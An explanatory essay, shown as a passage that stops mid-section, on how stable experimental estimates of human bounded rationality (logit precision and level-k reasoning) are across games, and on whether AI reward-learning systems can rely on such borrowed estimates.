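# How stable are estimates of human rationality, and can AI systems rely on them?

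## Two measures of human rationality and their use in AI

Bounded rationality is decision-making by people with limited time, attention and willingness to calculate. They often miss the option with the highest payoff. Knowing that this happens is enough for some purposes, but forecasting how a crowd of bidders will behave, or inferring what someone wants from their choices, requires knowing how much people err and in what way. Economists measure this by fitting a model of imperfect choice to observed decisions, which yields a number.

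Logit precision, which economists write as λ, measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Level of reasoning measures how many steps ahead a person thinks when reasoning about other people who are also reasoning. AI researchers use both measures, and they usually take the values from an earlier experiment, a different group of people, or a convenient default. This is safe only if the values also hold for the people and task they are applied to.

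### Logit precision

Suppose a person faces several options, each with an expected payoff (the average of what it might pay, weighted by probability). Under the logit rule, the chance of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(λ × payoff of i) / [sum over all options j of exp(λ × payoff of j)]

With two options, the probability of choosing the first reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−λx)), where x is the first option's payoff minus the second's. If λ = 1 per dollar and the first option pays one dollar more, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time and gives up a dollar the other 27%. With a gap of three dollars the figure rises to 95%, and with a gap of ten cents it falls to about 52%. The rule's main advantage over a model in which people slip up some fixed share of the time is that it makes expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. At λ = 0 payoffs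 have no influence and choice is random, while at very large λ the person always takes the best option.

λ has units, which is easy to forget. A precision of 1 per dollar describes the same behaviour as 0.01 per cent, and an experimenter who pays in tokens will report a λ per token. Nobody can compare two estimates before converting them, and even then a dollar may not mean the same to a student as to a fund manager.

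Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was stronger and found that they made more errors when the two were close. They also derive the formula by assuming that a random disturbance, divided by λ, is added to the payoff of each option and that the person picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and all follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the person's choices follow the logit rule.

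The disturbance can be a misjudgement or, in the view more common in applied economics, something the person cares about that the analyst cannot see. λ combines the two, so a low estimate may describe a careless person or a careful one whose tastes the analyst left out. There is little reason to expect those omitted tastes to stay the same from one task to the next.

### Quantal response equilibrium

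In a game, where one person's payoff depends on what others do, λ also affects what people should expect of each other. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which everybody does the best they can given what everybody else does. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, relaxed the assumption that players always choose their best option. In their quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player chooses by the logit rule or a similar noisy one, and correctly anticipates the probabilities of the others' choices. As λ grows, the prediction approaches a Nash equilibrium.

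In one prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players earn 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 12 and the other player earns nothing. A player therefore earns 5 less by cooperating if the partner cooperates and 4 less if the partner defects, so Nash equilibrium predicts no cooperation. Goeree and colleagues calculate that about 15% of choices in the QRE are cooperative at λ = 0.4, and almost none at λ = 4. When Andreoni and Miller ran this game with partners who changed every round, the cooperation rate was mostly between 10% and 20%.

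The same λ of 0.4 also predicts behavior well in other games. In another prisoner's dilemma, with different payoffs, it predicts a cooperation rate close to the 20–25% that experimenters observed. In a "battle of the sexes" game, where two players both earn nothing unless exactly one of them gives way, it predicts that players give way about 40% of the time. Players actually gave way 37% of the time, while the symmetric Nash equilibrium predicts 25%.

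The evidence that this estimate of λ carries over between games is suggestive but thin. In a prisoner's dilemma, QRE can match any cooperation rate below one half with a suitable λ, so a good fit there proves little. The battle of the sexes is a somewhat better test, but it is only one game. Goeree and colleagues themselves caution that there is no reason in advance to expect a λ that predicts one experiment well to predict another with different subjects and payment rules.

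### Levels of reasoning

The second measure is based on a different explanation of people's errors. In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so a good guess is 33. A player who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22, and one who expects 22 should guess 15. Repeating this reasoning without end leads to a guess of zero, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

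The level-k model classifies people by how many of these steps they take. A level-0 player does not think strategically and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0, a level-2 player the best reply to level-1, and so on. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the two-thirds game in classroom sessions of 15 to 18 people, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13), and other sessions with a target of half the average. In the first round, nobody chose zero. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or higher.

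The average first guess in the two-thirds sessions was just under 37, so the best guess was about 25. A player who proved that zero was the equilibrium and guessed zero would have lost to one who stopped after two steps of reasoning.

So a low level does not necessarily mean that a person reasons poorly. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, describe a person's level more precisely as a belief about how sophisticated the opponents are. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, think people stop reasoning early mainly because they expect others to, though they grant that the evidence is not conclusive. If they are right, a person's level should shift whenever the opponents change, even if the person's ability does not.

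Level-0 needs a second look, because everything above it rests on it. Most researchers assume that a level-0 player is equally likely to choose any option. Yet when they estimate how many such people there are, the answer is usually few or none. Crawford and colleagues therefore treat level-0 as a picture in the head of a level-1 player, who needs some first guess about the others. Change that picture and everybody's level changes with it. Had the starting point been 100, the steps would have run 67, 44, 30, and a person who guessed 30 would count as level 3. Nagel, starting from 50, counts the same guess as level 1. (Nagel checked 100 as a starting point and found that it did not suit most subjects.)

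There is something odd about a level-2 player who believes that every other person in the room is exactly level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, dropped that assumption. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a player at any level expects a mix of all lower levels, in the proportions in which they really occur, and overlooks anyone at the same level or above. One number, τ, fixes the whole population. It is the average level, and the share of people at level k follows the Poisson formula

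f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

At τ = 1.5, this puts 22% of people at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3 and 7% higher up. A level-2 player assumes there are two level-0 players for every three at level 1. The average guess of such a group is 40, so the level-2 player guesses about 27 instead of 22.

QRE and the cognitive hierarchy model each relax a different assumption of Nash equilibrium. In a QRE, people have correct beliefs about each other but make noisy choices, while in a cognitive hierarchy, people above level 0 make the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs are wrong. Data can sometimes distinguish the two models. Crawford and colleagues point out that guesses in Nagel's game and its successors cluster at particular numbers such as 33 and 22, a pattern that QRE cannot produce with any reasonable kind of noise. Level-k models are still in use, and *Reasoning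 about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) treats them as the leading example of one of two prominent approaches to strategic thinking.

### How researchers estimate the numbers

Researchers usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood. For each candidate value, they calculate the probability that the model assigns to each choice people actually made, and multiply those probabilities together. The estimate is the value with the largest product. Suppose 100 people each choose between two options one dollar apart in value, and 73 take the better one. The product is largest where the formula gives 73%, which is at λ almost exactly 1 per dollar. If 80 people had taken the better option, the estimate would have been about 1.4.

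Estimating λ from games takes more work, because each candidate λ has its own equilibrium, which a computer must find before it can score the data. Researchers also have to decide which data each λ should cover. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) note in *S Equilibrium* that some papers fit one λ to all the data, others fit one for each game, and others fit one for each player. An average across players can look stable even when the individual values change considerably.

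Estimating levels raises a further difficulty, because the entire product is zero if the model assigns zero probability to even one choice that somebody made. A strict level-k model would fail, since few people guess exactly 22.2. Most researchers therefore let people at level 1 and above make errors, often logit errors, so a level-k estimate commonly comes with its own λ. They then assign each person the level that makes that person's choices most likely. In the cognitive hierarchy model, the random level-0 players prevent zero probabilities, because they choose every option with at least a small probability.

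For 24 sets of guessing-game data, Camerer and colleagues used a simpler method, choosing the τ that best reproduced the average guess. The values averaged 1.61 and ranged from 0 to 4.9. For 60 other games, they used maximum likelihood to estimate τ separately for each game. The median was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.98 and 2.21. They concluded that τ = 1.5 would give reliable predictions in new games. One could as easily conclude the opposite from the range of estimates. Which conclusion is right depends on how much less accurate a forecast becomes when τ is off by one.

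Fitting a parameter also doesn't prove that the model is right. Goeree and García-Pola tested QRE and level-k on a broad set of experimental games. The data contradicted both models' predictions about choices in most of the games, and their predictions about beliefs in all of them. In one game with three options, 88% of choices went to the same option, but no λ yields a QRE in which that option is the most popular. Players were responding sensibly to inaccurate beliefs, which QRE rules out. An estimation program would still have produced a best-fitting λ for that game, but the value would not have measured how precise the players were. There is a separate problem of how much anyone can learn about these parameters from choices, even with unlimited data.

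### Where AI systems use them

The most common use is in reward learning, where an AI system infers what people want from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a general formulation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, which treats every piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether or not anyone listed them. A person who compares two video clips chooses between two robot behaviours, and a person who presses the off switch chooses that over leaving the robot running. The designer matches each option to a robot behaviour, and the probability that the person picks an option is then proportional to exp(λ × the reward of the matching behaviour). The same formula covers demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and several other kinds of feedback.

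This is the logit rule again. AI researchers call a person who follows it Boltzmann-rational, and they usually write β where economists write λ. Jeon and colleagues also justify the rule by showing that it follows if we assume that a person falls short of the best available reward by a given average amount, and assume as little else as possible. A larger shortfall means a lower λ.

An economist in a laboratory sets the payoffs and estimates λ, whereas a reward-learning system has to infer the payoffs, so in the basic version somebody must supply λ. It sets how much noise the system assumes in a person's choices. With a higher λ, the system treats a single choice as stronger evidence of what the person wants. An economist who gets λ wrong will misdescribe some subjects, while a designer who gets it wrong may build a system that infers the wrong preferences for its user.

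Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy could also help AI systems that negotiate with people, compete with them or share a road with them, because such systems need a model of how people reason about others. Some researchers have also proposed building a model of limited human rationality into the AI's objective, for example by rewarding the system for people's ability to reach many possible goals.

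### Four meanings of "stable"

Whether any of these uses can rely on borrowed estimates depends on what "stable" means. Georganas and colleagues note that the level-k model alone does not limit how much a person's level can change between games. Without an added restriction, a person's level in one game therefore does not predict their level in the next. They propose several possible restrictions on individuals and treat the distribution of levels in a population separately. These distinctions also apply to λ, and it is useful to distinguish four meanings of "stable".

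In the strictest sense, an estimate of rationality is stable if a person's value is the same in every setting. A person who reasons at level 2 in a guessing game would also do so in an auction, and a person with a λ of 1 per dollar would keep that value when the task, the stakes or the year changed. Only this kind of stability would let a designer copy a value from a paper and use it without further thought.

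A weaker requirement is that the measure rank people in the same order across games. Suppose three players reason at levels 0, 1 and 2 in a hard game and at 1, 2 and 3 in an easier one. Their order is the same even though each player's level has changed. That would be good evidence that the measure reflects something lasting about a person, as a school test might, but it would not tell a designer which level to enter in an AI system.

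Stability can also mean that the distribution of levels in the population stays the same. If a hundred people, half at level 1 and half at level 2, all swapped levels in the next game, the distribution would not change. A forecast of the average guess would be unaffected, but a household assistant that must interpret one particular user would have learned nothing it could use. Crawford and colleagues describe the distribution of levels as fairly stable across settings, with most of the weight on levels 1 and 2. That claim is about the population, and it could be true even if each person's level changed at random from one game to the next.

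Finally, an estimate may change, but predictably. Everybody's level might drop in more complicated games, or λ might rise with practice at a known rate. Georganas and colleagues accept that a model can still have predictive power when levels vary, provided that the changes are predictable. For most AI purposes this would be enough, since a designer could correct for the setting. But the rule for predicting the changes has to be set before the data are seen, because afterwards somebody can always find an explanation that fits the results. Camerer and colleagues say that nothing in their model requires τ to stay fixed across games or groups of people. They suggested that a rule might be based on people thinking further when thinking is easier for them or pays better, but they left the details to later research.

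## What can and cannot be estimated from choices

Two studies can report different values of λ because people behaved differently or because the choices did not determine λ. The second is an identification problem. Data identify a parameter if enough data of that kind would determine its value. Choices alone identify neither λ nor a person's level of reasoning, so each estimate also depends on an assumption about the scale of payoffs or about how non-strategic players behave. Changing that assumption can affect the estimate in exactly the same way as a change in the person.

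### λ and the size of payoffs

In the logit rule, λ is always multiplied by a payoff, so if a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time, we learn only that λ times the payoff gap equals 1. If the gap is one dollar, λ is 1 per dollar. If the same person also picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is four dollars, λ is 0.25 per dollar for that choice.

We can conclude that the person became four times less precise only if we assume, as the logit rule does, that errors have a fixed size in dollars. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, doubt this where payoffs vary widely. They point out that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They discuss an alternative from the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to its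 payoff raised to some power. Suppose the one-dollar gap was a choice between $1 and $2, and the four-dollar gap a choice between $4 and $8. With a power of 1.44, Luce's rule gives a 73% chance of choosing the larger amount both times. So estimated precision falls by three-quarters under the logit rule but doesn't change under Luce's.

Luce's rule works only with positive payoffs. If we add $100 to both options in the first choice, it predicts that the person will pick the better one barely more than half the time, while the logit rule predicts no change. Which rule is more accurate depends on the task. In an experiment by Laury and Holt, mentioned by Goeree and colleagues, payoffs ranged from several dollars to several hundred, and choices did not become less variable as the payoffs rose. The power rule fitted those choices better.

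The estimate also depends on parts of the design other than payoffs. In *On mu from the logistic quantal-response equilibrium*, Veszteg (2012) found that the estimated error parameter shifts when an experimenter changes the set of available strategies, even if the change makes no strategic difference. Correcting the estimates afterwards helps with comparisons between games, but a reader comparing values of λ from two papers will usually have to make the correction themselves.

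### When the payoffs are unknown

A reward-learning system has to infer the payoffs as well. Suppose a household assistant sees its user choose tea over coffee 73% of the time. λ could be 1 and tea worth 1 more than coffee, or λ could be 4 and tea worth 0.25 more. Doubling every reward and halving λ doesn't change any choice probability, so observing more choices of this kind would not help the assistant tell which is right.

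The assistant can still learn the ratios between one user's preferences. If the user also picks tea over water 95% of the time, the gap between tea and water is about three times the gap between tea and coffee, whatever λ is. That may be enough for one user making one kind of choice. It isn't enough when the assistant has to make a single pot for two people and the second picks coffee over tea 95% of the time. If both people are equally precise, the second person's preference is about three times as strong and the pot should be coffee. But the two preferences could also be equally strong, with the second person about three times as precise.

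Something outside the choices has to set the scale of utility. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) shows that an analyst who fixes the scale of a player's utility can then recover the size of the errors. In an experiment, money can set the scale. A designer could also give the user a task with known rewards, estimate λ there and use that estimate for the choice between tea and coffee. AI researchers have tried calibration tasks of this sort, but the method assumes that λ is stable across the two tasks.

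### How much a good fit proves

The argument so far has assumed the logit rule, but the general form of QRE requires only that the random disturbances to payoffs average zero and that one player's are independent of another's. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that under these conditions alone, QRE can match any pattern of play in any single game, as long as players choose every option at least occasionally. This result holds if the disturbances on different options can have different distributions, or if they have identical distributions but can be correlated.

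Goeree, Holt and Palfrey give an example in which one person chooses between two options, worth 1 and 2. The better option has no disturbance. The worse one has a disturbance of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero. The worse option therefore appears to be worth 3 nine times out of ten, so a model meant to describe imperfect maximization predicts that the person will choose it 90% of the time.

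A close fit in one game is therefore no evidence for QRE unless the researcher restricted the disturbances beforehand, and repeating the game does not help. Haile and colleagues show that if the payoffs are also unknown, play in a single game provides no information about them. This is worse than the assistant's problem, where the ratios could still be estimated. The result also applies to a person choosing alone.

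Researchers rarely use all this freedom. They normally assume that disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, which is why Goeree and colleagues, in their later primer on QRE, call the criticism irrelevant to practice. That goes a little too far, because how much the standard assumption rules out depends on the game. In a three-option game that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed, once λ passes a threshold, QRE predicts that players almost never choose one of the options. It allows nearly any split between the other two, as long as players choose the Nash option at least as often as the alternative. The researcher then has one free parameter and one proportion to match. Haile and colleagues suggest simulating the range of possible QRE outcomes before interpreting a fit, which seems like good advice.

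Goeree, Holt and Palfrey wrote *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* in response to an earlier draft of this proof. They drop the disturbances and put four conditions directly on behaviour. Every option has some chance of being chosen, and these probabilities change smoothly with payoffs. A player chooses an option more often when its expected payoff rises, and chooses better options more often than worse ones. The conditions do not assume the logit rule, but they exclude the construction above.

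The conditions also exclude most outcomes in some games. In matching pennies, one player (Row) wins if the two choices match, and the other (Column) wins if they differ. Suppose each wins or loses 1, except that Row wins 9 when Row plays Up and Column plays Left. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in six. A regular QRE requires Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between one-sixth and one-half of the time. These ranges cover a sixth of all possible combinations of the two players' probabilities. The conditions also imply that Row will play Up more often if the prize of 9 increases, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change. Several experiments have found that Row does play Up more often when the prize is larger.

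This makes QRE falsifiable, but it does less to make estimates of λ testable, because a logit model with a separate λ for each player can produce every point in the permitted region. Some pair of λs will therefore perfectly fit any result that does not refute the theory.

Predicting behavior in one game from behavior in another also requires assuming that the distribution of disturbances stays the same when the payoffs change, which Haile and colleagues call invariance. For the logit rule, this means a constant λ. Anyone who wants to reuse an estimate of λ in a different setting needs evidence that λ is stable, but economists who test QRE across games usually assume this. If a test fails, QRE may be wrong, or λ may have changed between games.

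Many researchers have avoided the issue. Haile and colleagues observed that papers typically estimate a new λ for each treatment, or version of an experiment, although the primer describes using the same model for all treatments as the norm. Haile and colleagues list mixed results from research that did hold the disturbances fixed. A single distribution accounted for the changes in behaviour across versions of the traveler's dilemma game. But a formal test with auction data rejected a fixed distribution, and Camerer and colleagues found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed.

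### A test of the logit curve

In a Bank of Canada working paper, Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the shape of the curve that links payoffs to choices. They had 100 students in Vienna play 200 rounds of matching pennies each, and varied two of the payoffs between 10 and 48 from round to round.

In their method, the researcher holds one player's own payoffs fixed and changes the opponent's. The opponent then plays differently, which changes the first player's expected gain from each option. Plotting the first player's choices against that expected gain traces out the curve. The researcher then changes the first player's own payoffs and traces the curve again. If the player responds to expected payoffs as in QRE, and the errors are invariant, the two curves must coincide. The researcher does not have to assume that the curve has the logit shape, or that 40 euros are worth exactly twice as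 much to the player as 20.

The data strongly rejected the logit curve. Students made more small and very large errors than it predicts, and fewer moderate ones. They also favoured whichever option was at the top of the screen, as if it paid about three euros more than it did. The standard model has no term for this bias, so it would show up as imprecision in a fitted λ.

Under the usual assumptions of logit errors and payoffs valued at face value, the test rejected, for 70% of the students, the hypothesis that they respond to their opponent's actual play in this noisy way. When Hoelzemann and colleagues let the data determine both the error curve and the value of money, the figure fell to 30%. Even that may be too high, since their simulations show that the test rejects too often with only 200 choices per person. For the group as a whole, the test rejected QRE under every set of assumptions,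 but with a flexible error curve, QRE's predictions still achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement over random guessing.

A logit model can fail because it assumes the wrong error distribution, even when players' choices are consistent with QRE. In one set of simulations, artificial players followed QRE exactly, but with lopsided errors. With 2,000 choices per dataset, an analyst who assumed logit errors rejected QRE in all 1,000 datasets, so a failed logit model should not be interpreted as a failure of rationality.

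### One λ for a mixed population

Pooling people who each follow the logit rule with a different λ can also produce an error curve with the wrong shape. *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* (Golman, 2011) shows that when a researcher fits a single λ to such a group's choices between two options, the fitted value is always below the group's average. The bias is close to zero when the two payoffs are nearly equal, but as the gap between them grows, the fitted value falls towards the lowest λ in the group.

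Suppose half the people in a group have a λ of 0.5 per dollar and half have a λ of 2, for an average of 1.25. A single λ fitted to the whole group's choices is almost exactly 1.25 when the payoff gap between the options is ten cents, 1.11 at one dollar, 0.69 at four dollars and 0.57 at ten. It falls because the people with the higher λ make almost no mistakes when a lot is at stake, so nearly all the mistakes come from the other half. A researcher who fitted one λ to each of the four treatments would report that precision falls steadily as payoffs rise, even though each person's λ stayed the same.

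The shift can be far larger. In a game that Guyer and Rapoport ran with 214 people, 90% chose an option that always paid 1 more than the other, which gives a λ of about 2.2. Golman notes that this result is compatible with half the people having a λ of 1.39 and the other half a λ of 461, which is practically perfect. If all payoffs were divided by 100, the first half would choose almost at random, the second half would still be right 99% of the time, and the fitted λ would be 108. Golman does not suggest that the real group was split this way, but the original data cannot rule it out, so they put almost no limit on the λ that the same people might produce in another game.

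With more than two options, the fitted λ is still usually below the true average. This happened in 93% of Golman's roughly 8,000 simulations, and the fitted λ was on average 85% of the true value. There is also direct evidence that λ varies within real groups. *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) found that a model with varying λs fitted the data significantly better than a model with a single λ.

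Golman's remedy is to estimate the behaviour of the whole mixture from choices that cover the full range of payoffs. This would make predictions consistent across games if individual λs are constant, but it requires much more from the data than most experiments provide. Without this estimate, we can still predict that people will make more mistakes when payoffs shrink, but not how many more.

### Levels and their starting point

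The level-k model has a similar weakness because it has to assume what a level-0 player does. Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game to make level-0 behavior obvious. Two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 points. A level-0 player, who ignores the other player, should ask for 20, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18, and level 3 for 17. About three-quarters of their subjects asked for 17, 18, or 19.

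Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, put the ten numbers in a row of boxes and paid the bonus to a player who chose the box immediately to the left of the opponent's. With the numbers in ascending order, this is the original game. In the "extreme" version, the boxes ran from 19 down to 11, with 20 still at the far right. A level-0 player still chooses 20, but the box to its left now contains 11, which becomes the level-1 choice. At the far left, 19 becomes the level-9 choice.

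In the original order, 77% of choices corresponded to levels 1 to 3, much as before. In the extreme version, the same people mostly chose 19 or 20. If the model is taken literally, rearranging the boxes led many of them to use nine steps of reasoning.

A much simpler explanation is that choosing 19 risks little. It gives up one point compared with 20 for a chance to win 20 points, so it is worthwhile if the opponent has more than a 5% chance of picking the next box. Choosing 11 gives up nine points, so it is worthwhile only if the opponent picks 20 at least 45% of the time, and in fact 27% did. People who expect others to be somewhat unpredictable will therefore like 19 in either order, however many steps they think ahead.

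Goeree and colleagues built this expectation into a model called noisy introspection, which resembles level-k with logit errors, except that players know that others make errors too. They fitted several models to the original version of the game and used the results to predict five other versions: the extreme version, an intermediate one, and three with numbers from 1 to 10. In the table, a score of 0% means that a model's predictions were no better than random guessing, and 100% means that they matched the observed frequencies exactly. λ is measured per point, and τ is the average level.

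| Model fitted to the original game | λ | τ | Score in the other five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, level-0 chooses 20 | 0.14 | 1.60 | 60% |
| Level-k, level-0 chooses at random | 0.77 | 0.97 | 49% |
| Noisy introspection | 0.54 | 1.39 | 81% |
| QRE | 0.32 | none | 79% |

All four rows come from the same 216 choices. The two level-k versions fitted those choices almost equally well, so nobody could have chosen between them from the original game. Yet one λ is more than five times the other, and the average level differs by more than half a step. A review that collected λ and τ from papers with different assumptions about level-0 could find differences this large between identical groups of people.

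Defenders of level-k can reply that the assumption about level-0 is wrong. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) repeated the extreme version in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method* and again found choices concentrated on 19 and 20. They used players' messages to teammates to identify 31 who were not thinking strategically, and only 12 of those suggested 20. If level-0 means what these players did, 19 becomes the level-1 choice and 20 the level-2 choice, which brings the levels back into the usual range. But a choice of 19 tells us little by itself, since it has now been classified as level 1, level 9 and level 1 again.

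### Ability or belief

Even once level-0 behavior is settled, a low level may reflect either limited ability or an expectation that others will stop reasoning early. Someone who can reason five steps but believes everyone else is at level 1 will make the same level-2 choice as someone who can reason only two steps, so no amount of data from that game can distinguish them.

In the extreme 11–20 game, even a level-0 choice can be ambiguous. Choosing 20 counts as level 0, a sign that the player ignored the opponent. But when only 27% of opponents choose 20, the level-1 choice of 11 earns 16.4 points on average, while choosing 20 guarantees 20 points. A player who foresaw this would have been right to reject 11 and might well have chosen 20.

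Asking people what they expect of others helps a little. Goeree, Louis and Zhang had subjects guess how many of the other 23 people in the session would choose each box. In 14 of 432 reports, the subject expected everybody to choose the same box, as a strict level-k player would. In more than four-fifths, the guesses were spread over three to seven boxes. The level-k models predicted these beliefs less accurately than assuming that subjects considered every box equally likely. So a level-k model may be wrong about a person's beliefs even when it predicts their choice correctly.

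The two explanations predict different behavior when the opponent changes, since only a person limited by belief will think further against a stronger one. An experimenter can control the belief by matching people with a computer program and telling them how many steps of reasoning it uses. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Chen, Fong and Lin (2025), in which people's levels were steadier from game to game against such programs than against other people. This suggests that some of the variation in measured levels comes from changing guesses about opponents. An estimate based on choices against human players does not separate these guesses from ability.

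## Experiments that follow the same people across games

To find out whether level of reasoning is a stable trait, researchers need to have the same people play several games and estimate each person's level separately for every game.

Stahl and Wilson (1995) ran an early test of this kind in *On Players' Models of Other Players*. Their 48 subjects played twelve games without learning the results. Stahl and Wilson used nine games to sort each subject into one of six types, including level 1, level 2 and a type that expects everybody to play the Nash equilibrium. They then used the other three games to calculate the probability that the subject still belonged to the same type. They called a subject stable if this probability was at least 15%, and 35 of the 48 subjects met that threshold.

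That threshold is lenient. The six types start with equal probabilities of about 17%, so a subject would pass even if their choices in the last three games gave no information about their type. A subject could also pass when the evidence favoured a different type by more than five to one. Georganas and colleagues think this method is likely to find more stability than estimating types independently in two sets of games.

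Somewhat better evidence comes from 22 similar games that Chong and colleagues ran in 2005. A person's average level in the first half of the games accounted for 37% of the variation in average levels in the second half, a correlation of about 0.6. So some people probably do tend to think further than others, at least in games of this type. But we cannot tell from an average over eleven games which level a person will use in the next one.

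### Undercutting games and guessing games

Georganas and colleagues had 116 students at Ohio State University play two quite different families of games, again without feedback. In the four undercutting games, both players pick a whole number from 1 to 7 or from 1 to 9, and a player can win $10 from the other by picking exactly one less. In one version, 4 also beats every higher number. A level-1 player picks 4 because it is the best choice against somebody who picks at random, a level-2 player picks 3, and a level-3 player picks 2. Anyone who reasons further picks 1, the Nash equilibrium.

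The six guessing games involve more arithmetic. In one of them, a player guesses a number from 215 to 815 and earns more the closer the guess is to 1.4 times the opponent's guess. The opponent guesses a number from 0 to 650 and aims for 0.9 times the player's guess. A level-1 player expects the opponent to guess 325 on average, so guesses 455. A level-2 player expects the opponent to be level-1 and guess about 464, so guesses 649. The equilibrium guess is 815.

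For each pair of games, Georganas and colleagues calculated how often a student had the same level in both. They compared this with the rate they would expect if every level were drawn at random. They also took pairs of students with different levels and checked whether the one with the higher level in one game had the lower level in the other. In the table's last column, 0 means that students always kept their order, and 1 is the value that random levels would produce. The bottom row compares one level estimated from all the undercutting games with one estimated from all the guessing games.

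| Comparison | Same level in both | Expected from random levels | Reversed orders per preserved order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 0.29 |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 0.89 |
| Undercutting against guessing | 27.3% | 29.4% | 1.10 |

A student's level in one undercutting game helped predict their level in another, and 39% of the students had the same level in all four. Levels in the guessing games were almost no help in predicting each other, and only 6% of the students had the same level in all six. Georganas and colleagues found no correlation between levels in the two families of games. Of two students, the one with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games than the higher one.

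The group's distribution of levels was steady across the undercutting games but not across the guessing games. The share of students at level 0 was under 1% in one guessing game and 43% in another, and the share playing the equilibrium ranged from 2% to 25%. These swings are hard to reconcile with the view of Crawford and colleagues that the distribution is fairly stable across settings. Georganas and colleagues also could not say which family of games was harder, so a researcher could not have corrected for difficulty before applying a level estimated in one family to the other.

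The level-k model may not describe how people chose their numbers in the guessing games, so it may be wrong to say that their levels changed. Only 14% of guesses exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0 or for the equilibrium. When Costa-Gomes and Crawford ran the same type of game in 2006, the figure was 49%. Their subjects read 19 screens of instructions and had to pass a test in which they worked out the best reply to a given guess, while the Ohio State students had five printed pages and no such test. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. If so, a person's estimated level depends partly on the training they received just before the experiment.

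Georganas and colleagues also changed the payoffs in a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the opponent did. Very few students chose it, and the overall pattern of guesses hardly changed. Students who were calculating a best reply to the guess they expected should have noticed the new payoffs. The researchers conclude that people have several rules of thumb for games, and that level-k reasoning is one that only some games trigger.

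The little consistency that remains in the guessing games may be a product of the statistical method. Of the 43 students who had the same level in at least four of the six guessing games, 37 were at level 1, and the model tends to classify stray guesses as level 1. A level-1 player thinks the opponent could guess anything, so no single guess looks much worse to that player than its neighbours. The logit curve for level 1 is therefore flat, and many stray guesses fit it. Georganas and colleagues point out that fitting the model to random numbers would typically make level 1 the most common level.

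The students also took five short tests before playing, including IQ questions, a memory test and the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three questions have tempting wrong answers. If a player's level reflected a lasting trait, at least some of these scores should predict it, but they generally did not. Players with higher levels did not earn more money either. Level-2 players earned the most, which Georganas and colleagues attribute to the number of level-1 opponents.

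### Changing one player's payoffs

Mistakes in classifying people can make stable people look unstable. Suppose that everyone has a fixed level and researchers identify it correctly 90% of the time in each of five sets of games. Cooper and colleagues calculate in a working paper that the researchers would get all five right for only 59% of people and conclude that the other 41% were inconsistent. Errors of this size cannot explain the mismatch between undercutting and guessing games, since about four-fifths of people would still be classified at the same level in both. But a test that did not require estimating a level would be better.

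*Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models* (Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 224 students at the University of Valencia each made 20 choices without feedback, in five classes of four games. Every choice was a multiple of ten from 110 to 200. Each player had a payoff parameter of either 20 or 80, and the four games in a class covered every combination of these values.

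One class of games was the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim an amount of money. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who made the lower claim also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each player has their own parameter, the stake, which is the size of their bonus or penalty.

A level-1 player expects to meet a level-0 player, who claims at random. If the level-1 player's own stake is 20, the best claim is 160 or 170, but at 80 the penalty makes high claims too risky and the best claim is 110. The other player's stake makes no difference, because a level-0 player would ignore it. A level-2 player expects to meet a level-1 player and does best by claiming one step less, whether their own stake is 20 or 80. Their best claim therefore depends only on the other player's stake.

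A level-1 player responds only to their own stake, and a level-2 player responds only to the other player's. Higher levels continue to alternate in this way. The same pattern holds in two more of the five classes: a price-setting game and a game that pays both players according to the lower of their two efforts. A person who stays at one level should therefore never respond to both stakes.

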